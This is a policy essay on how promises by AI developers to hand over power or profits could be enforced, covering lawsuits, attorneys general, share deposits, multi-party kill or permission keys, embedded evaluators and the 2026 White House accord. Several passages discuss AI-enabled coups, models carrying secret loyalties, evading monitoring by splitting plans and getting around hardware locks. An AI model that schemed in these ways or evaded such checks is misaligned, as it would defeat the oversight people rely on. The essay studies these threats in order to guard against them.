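When a company lists its shares, it has to describe its structure in a prospectus. If the prospectus is false or misleading about something important, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For other public statements, such as speeches and social media posts, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that the statement caused them to lose money.

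Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how much a public statement can cost. In May 2022 he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. In March 2026 a jury found that he had misled investors, whose lawyer estimates they may be owed $2.6 billion. *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he filed his appeal brief in November, arguing that the investors failed to prove his words caused their losses and that they shouldn't have been allowed to sue as a group. The investors still haven't been paid, more than four years after the post.

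Promises about safety or control are often too vague for this kind of claim. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic later rushed out a model, an investor would have to show that Amodei's statement was misleading when he made it. He could reply that he had been sincere and that the model had seemed safe enough.

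A specific statement about control would be easier to challenge. Suppose Anthropic told investors that the trustees were independent, when the trustees had secretly agreed with the founders on whom to elect. If the agreement became public and the shares fell 10% from the offering price, investors would lose about $110 billion and have a strong reason to sue. If the shares instead rose because investors were glad the trust was weaker, they would have no loss to claim, even though they had been deceived in the same way.

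Any compensation would also go to investors, not to the public. And a company can protect itself by disclosing its weaknesses in advance. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risks and describes the founders' voting power. Investors who bought shares after reading this can hardly complain that the founders control the company.

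The listing has still made promises about control easier to examine. Mowshowitz could study the founders' powers because Anthropic had to publish them. OpenAI would have to publish similar information if it listed, but its critics worry about how much it would have to disclose. Bracy and Aguilar write that the US securities regulator has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations.

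### New owners with money at stake

A listing also means more people want the company to make money. Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they can sell their shares. If that lowered the share price, raising money would become more expensive for Anthropic, and employees' stock would be worth less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has a duty to balance profit against its mission. Anthropic's leaders would then have a reason to reassure investors that the mission wouldn't cost them much.

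Anthropic's new owners include AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which together bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal. Several of them supply the chips or computing that AI developers need, so Anthropic has reasons to listen to them even if they have few votes.

Anthropic could also join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days. Funds that follow the index would then buy its shares on behalf of ordinary savers. If a court later ordered Anthropic to delay its models or give up some of its profits, many of those savers would lose money. More people would be able to sue the company, but more would also have a reason to oppose such lawsuits.

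### Consumer law and lawsuits by the public

Consumer regulators can act even when no charity or investor is involved. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). New York's attorney general had demanded records on subjects including advertising, health data and the treatment of children and elderly people. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

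An investigation by so many states is harder to escape than one state's supervision, because a company can't move away from all its customers. But these officials are mainly asking how OpenAI treats the people who use its products. To bring a consumer case over a promise to share power, a state would probably have to show that the promise misled customers, which would be hard because few people choose a chatbot based on who elects the developer's board.

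Private groups are also trying consumer law. Moran (2026) writes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs ask for an order to stop unlawful conduct, but only if they have lost money or property because of it. People who might suffer from a future concentration of power would find it hard to show such a loss before it happened, and by then they might be asking a court to restrain a much stronger company.

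### The attorney general as the main enforcer

An attorney general avoids many of these problems, at least for OpenAI. The office represents the public, can sue without having lost money, and can demand documents before it sues. It can ask a court to recover a charity's assets or remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the best record of any enforcer so far, because their 2025 review helped keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI.

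The attorneys general had unusual leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure, because investors were waiting and a lawsuit could have delayed the deal. They could get commitments by withholding their agreement. Now that OpenAI has restructured, they have to sue and win. An official who approved a deal may also be slow to argue that it isn't working, although California's lawsuit over the escaped agents suggests that this hasn't stopped Rob Bonta. If OpenAI asked for easier terms before a listing, as the legal scholar Jesse Fried thinks it might, the attorneys general would regain some leverage.

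Staffing is a more lasting problem. The state lawyers who supervise OpenAI's charity also supervise the other charities in their state, and few government lawyers are experts on advanced AI. Hiring outside experts, as Delaware did for its review, works for a single transaction, but a state would need more permanent expertise to follow what happens inside OpenAI from month to month.

Voters in both states elect their attorney general. This can encourage enforcement, since suing a powerful AI company may be popular. It also means that nobody can promise how the office will behave. The Foundation's warrant can't pay out until 2040, and California will hold at least three more elections for attorney general before then. A later attorney general might owe favours to the industry or care more about other kinds of crime.

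California and Delaware also gain a great deal from the companies they supervise. AI investment has helped California's budget, and Delaware collects substantial fees and taxes from companies incorporated there. Companies can credibly threaten to leave, as Tesla showed in 2024 when it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. OpenAI has to notify California before it moves its headquarters, but state officials who fear losing a company may go easier on it long before they receive any notice.

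The attorney general is a weaker substitute for other enforcers in Anthropic's case because no charity controls the company. Officials can sue it under consumer and public safety laws, but they have no general power to make its directors follow its mission. Enforcing the mission falls mainly to the trustees and to any shareholders willing to sue over a decision that may have benefited them financially.

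### If the firm is stronger than the court

Developers can challenge in court the laws that help others monitor them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. A trial court has refused to suspend the law, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten other disclosure laws too. If the company wins, enforcers may find it harder to learn what any developer is doing.

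A plaintiff can also win the case and still get no useful remedy. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure. A judge could order the company to pay for such damage, but the company might not have the money.

An order to change who runs a company is harder still to enforce if the government depends on that company. Suppose a state's hospitals, police and tax office all used one developer's systems, and a judge ordered the developer's leaders to hand over control. The leaders could refuse, or warn that the systems might fail during the change. Officials would then have to risk a breakdown of public services to enforce the order.

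Judges can restrain AI developers today because developers need banks, chips, staff and customers, and most of these are in places where courts can enforce their orders. Every route in the table relies on this still being true when the handover is due.

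## What would make a promised handover hold once the promiser is stronger?

A promised handover would depend less on the courts if the developer gave something up early, or if outsiders held something it needed.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. The project could then give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. Forethought acknowledges that this scenario is speculative. Slower progress would leave outsiders with leverage for longer, but they have to choose safeguards before they know how fast progress will be.

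### Handing over shares and votes now

A developer that promises a tenth of its future wealth could give away a tenth of its shares today. If it later changed its mind, it would have to take the shares back from their owners, which is much harder than withholding shares it had only promised. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and its right to appoint directors are the closest working example.

The model in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would spread ownership much further, by letting individuals, charities, investment funds and governments all over the world buy shares in the companies building AGI. Bostrom argues that property law may be sturdier than any institution invented specially for AGI, and that powerful investors would defend it because their money depended on it. In a preamble to a later version, he calls the model "basically the status quo"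 and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

Millions of people can own a company that a few people control. One version of Bostrom's model has three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share, and founders could get the 1,000-vote shares. If everyone else held one-vote shares, founders with about 0.1% of the stock would have half the votes. Bostrom's numbers are illustrative, and he would prefer to spread votes widely as well as ownership. But Anthropic's listing also let the public buy shares while its founders kept a majority of the general vote.

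New shareholders may oppose a handover that would cut profits, so early transfers protect the public best if some of the votes go to people or bodies that don't depend on the share price. Even then, the recipients can only outvote the company's leaders, and would need a court to enforce the vote if the leaders ignored it.

### Deposits that a promise-breaker would lose

A developer could also place something valuable with a third party, who would give it away if the developer broke its promise. In *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) explained how companies use such "hostages" to make their promises to each other believable. Because the holder may be tempted to keep the hostage, he wrote, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one. An AI developer could reduce the same temptation by arranging for a lost deposit to go to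 someone other than whoever decides whether the promise was broken.

The deposit has to grow with the firm. In the earlier example, the firm that became fifty times richer came out $40 billion ahead by breaking its promise. Losing a $40 billion deposit would have cancelled that gain, provided the firm was certain to lose it for breaking the promise. No young company can set aside $40 billion, but its founders could deposit $800 million of shares, which would be worth $40 billion if their value grew as fast as the firm's.

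The deposited shares must belong to the people who make the decision. If the company instead promised to issue new shares as a penalty, the loss would be spread across all its shareholders, and its leaders might hardly notice. Altman, who says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, would have little to deposit. Someone who expected to dominate the world economy might not care about losing $40 billion, so a deposit is better suited to a promise about money than to one about control.

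Since 1977, for example, US federal law has generally required coal companies to post a bond before they mine, which regulators can use to restore the land if the company doesn't. But regulators let some large companies "self-bond", accepting their promise to pay instead of a deposit because they looked rich enough. Several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with hundreds of millions of dollars of clean-up costs backed only by these promises. Officials may be similarly tempted to trust a trillion-dollar AI developer without a deposit.

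### Keys held by several parties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to seize power, and recommends giving several independent groups access. A stricter version would let the most capable systems run only if several parties approved.

Bostrom mentions a related arrangement in which any *n* of *m* key holders could together disable critical AI hardware remotely. It matters a great deal whether the keys are needed to run the system or to stop it. Suppose there are five key holders, four of whom must agree, and a controller has a 30% chance of bribing or frightening each one.

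| What the keys do | How many holders the controller must win over | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the system to run | Four | About 3% |
| Shut the system down | Two | About 47% |

The numbers are invented, and a controller that could frighten one holder could probably frighten the others too. But permission keys have an advantage, because the system stops if the holders do nothing, whereas shutdown keys require them to organise against someone powerful.

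The internet has used such a scheme since 2010. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps a digital key that lets computers check that the master list of domains is genuine. ICANN normally needs at least three of seven outside volunteers to use it. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff. That was sensible, but an AI controller could also cite an emergency to collect the keys.

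A developer that wanted to resist could move its models to hardware without locks, or use its AI to get around the locks. Key holders would therefore have to know about every large computing site the developer used, and chipmakers would probably have to build the locks into the chips. Bostrom also suggests putting data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort.

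### Deciding when the handover is due

None of these devices helps if the developer alone can decide that the handover isn't due yet. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, any declaration of AGI now goes to an independent panel, and a handover promise could likewise send the question of whether the handover is due to such a panel. The panel could judge this more easily if the trigger were something measurable, such as the company's revenue or computing capacity.

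The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, combined a measurable trigger with a deposit. Investors paid in advance and would lose money if an outside firm calculated that an outbreak had met conditions on deaths, spread and growth. Covid-19 met them in April 2020, and poor countries received about $196 million. Nobody had to sue the investors, because the bank already had their money. The rules were reliable but slow, since the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic in March.

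A final date would protect against a handover condition that is never met. For example, control could pass to the recipient in 2032 unless an independent body agreed to a delay. The developer would then need that body's agreement to keep its power, whereas under most of today's promises it only needs to wait.

### How the US government gave up control of internet names

The best example of such a deadline also involves ICANN. In the 1990s the US government had the final say over changes to the internet's master list of domains, such as .com and the codes for each country. In June 1998 the Commerce Department promised to hand management of names and addresses to a private nonprofit by September 2000 at the latest. ICANN began work that autumn, but the government kept the final say over the list.

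By 2005 the government seemed to have abandoned its promise. It announced that it would keep authorising changes to the list, and it gave no end date. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. The leaders of ICANN and other technical bodies called for a faster move to global control, and several governments already wanted a United Nations agency to take over.

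In March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would give up its oversight of ICANN if internet users, companies and engineers could agree on a plan. The plan had to keep the system secure and open, and could not put another government or a group of governments in charge. Agreeing on a plan took two years and produced new checks on ICANN, including a way for its community to remove directors and reject budgets. Some members of Congress tried to block the handover, and four states sued to stop it, but a judge refused their request. The government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016, 16 years after the original deadline.

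The US government kept its promise to give up its oversight role without a court forcing it to, partly because the role brought it little. Officials mostly checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, and keeping the role gave foreign governments an argument for taking over. ICANN had also been doing the technical work for years, so it had already shown it could do the job. And once the contract was due to expire, the handover would go ahead unless the contract was extended again, so opponents needed Congress or a judge to stop it.

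The government's power over the list was also limited from the start. Independent organisations run the servers that publish it, and networks around the world choose to use those servers, so the networks could have switched to another list if Washington had abused its power. As the internet spread, the United States became a smaller part of it. An AI developer with a long lead would instead be growing stronger relative to others, and would be giving up far more than a checking role.

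### AI systems that refuse to help seize power

In the past, someone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that AI could replace these people, which would remove the chance that enough of them would refuse. They propose building AI systems that would refuse instead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already includes a rule against helping anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

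The developer trains the model, so it could evade the rule by keeping a version without it for its own use. It could also build in a *secret loyalty*, so that a model which seemed to obey the law would serve one person when it mattered. A published rule is much weaker than one that outsiders can check in every version the developer uses, including those it never releases. If the developer shut the inspectors out, the inspectors could at least warn people before the developer finished retraining its systems.

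Nobody has yet shown that such inspections work. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. The rule is also hard to write. A broad rule might stop an elected government from enforcing its laws, while a controller could evade a narrow one by splitting a plan into harmless-looking tasks.

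### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Inspectors now work inside two AI developers. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work there. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

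The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
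|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with desks and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models covertly work against the developer's intentions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, periods and questions outside the agreed scope, and whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
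| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly object to redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz credits the company with choosing capable evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but notes that none of the four projects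 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

For a promised handover, that is the most important thing to check. Apollo's project also looks for a different danger from the one in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It tests whether models secretly work against OpenAI, so a model that secretly served OpenAI's leaders could pass.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publication could still make an enforcer more likely to act, and if a developer sent its evaluators away shortly before a handover, the public would at least know that something was wrong.

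The companies also choose who evaluates them. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend on it financially. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Several evaluators have published an open letter against such ties. Letting an outside body choose and pay the evaluators would solve much of this problem.

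### Protecting staff who object

Employees may notice a plan to break a promise before any evaluator does. They can refuse to carry it out or tell somebody who can stop it, but they are more likely to act if they won't lose their careers over it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had promised to cover their losses. Nobody has made a similar offer to staff who want to restrain the company.

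In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

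Apollo's terms offer little help to a worried employee. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

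California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but a plan to keep power beyond a promised date might not qualify. The US securities regulator goes further and pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which can make up for a lost career. A similar reward for reporting a broken handover promise would be most useful soon, while developers still need human employees.

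### From a voluntary accord to a law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets up no common auditor or method of testing.

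The administration has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it said, but the accord is about keeping models safe, and its four steps don't cover who controls the models or who gets the profits.

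The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which would stop developers from dropping them at will. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they don't follow it. A legislature could treat handover promises the same way, though it would need stronger penalties, because California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of OpenAI's latest valuation.

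A law that gave the government control of the most capable AI would move the commitment problem from developers to the government. Officials might promise to use their new power temporarily and for everyone, then find reasons to keep it. They would also control the police and the army, and could change the law that restrained them. Bostrom notes that even Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, so a secret national project might escape normal democratic control.

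Bostrom also questions whether a national project would be fairer than private ownership. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. The comparison shows that a democracy can still exclude most of humanity, though it leaves out the difference between a vote that every citizen has and one that people must buy.

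He would have governments promise not to nationalise AGI companies or single them out for punitive taxes, and would make the companies as difficult as possible to seize. These measures would protect investors from a greedy government, but they could equally protect whoever controls such a company from a government trying to enforce a handover.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes dividing control among countries, partly to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

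### The case against binding tightly

A promise that nobody can break is dangerous if its terms are wrong. The chosen recipient might become corrupt, incompetent or authoritarian before the handover. A controller that could see this would have good reason to refuse, but a controller that only wanted to keep power would give the same reason.

Transferring control in stages would reduce this risk. Intelsat began in 1964 with an American company holding about 61% of the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40%. The United States had the best satellite technology, but it wanted other countries to join and help pay. The interim period let those countries learn how to run the system. An AI developer could transfer a tenth of its votes each year, with an independent body able to pause the transfers if the recipient broke agreed conditions. The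 developer must not have that power, because it could then pause the transfers forever.

Competition is another reason to doubt such promises, and it was a factor when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Bostrom observes that if one of several companies holds back a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it.

This objection is much stronger against pauses and large payments than against sharing votes, because a company can change who elects its board without slowing its research. If a promise would be a serious burden, it could take effect only when named rivals accept the same terms, as in Bova and colleagues' model of the windfall clause. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they already have a place to negotiate. But the accord includes no Chinese developer, and any company could block such a promise by refusing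 to sign, so each developer should also make some commitments that don't depend on its rivals.

Rules set early may also fit later circumstances badly. If the US government had met its deadline in 2000, it would have handed the internet's master list to ICANN, then two years old, without the checks ICANN accepted in 2016. The delay probably produced a better handover, but it was risky because the government could have decided during those 16 years to keep control permanently.

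A developer could correct mistakes in its promise without being able to excuse itself from it if every change needed the consent of an outsider whom the developer didn't appoint or pay. OpenAI's agreement with California already works roughly like this. In an emergency, the developer could make a change alone, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless the outsider approved it. The developer also couldn't be allowed to renew the change alone, or it could keep extending its power 90 days at a time, much as James I kept renewing his one-year loan.
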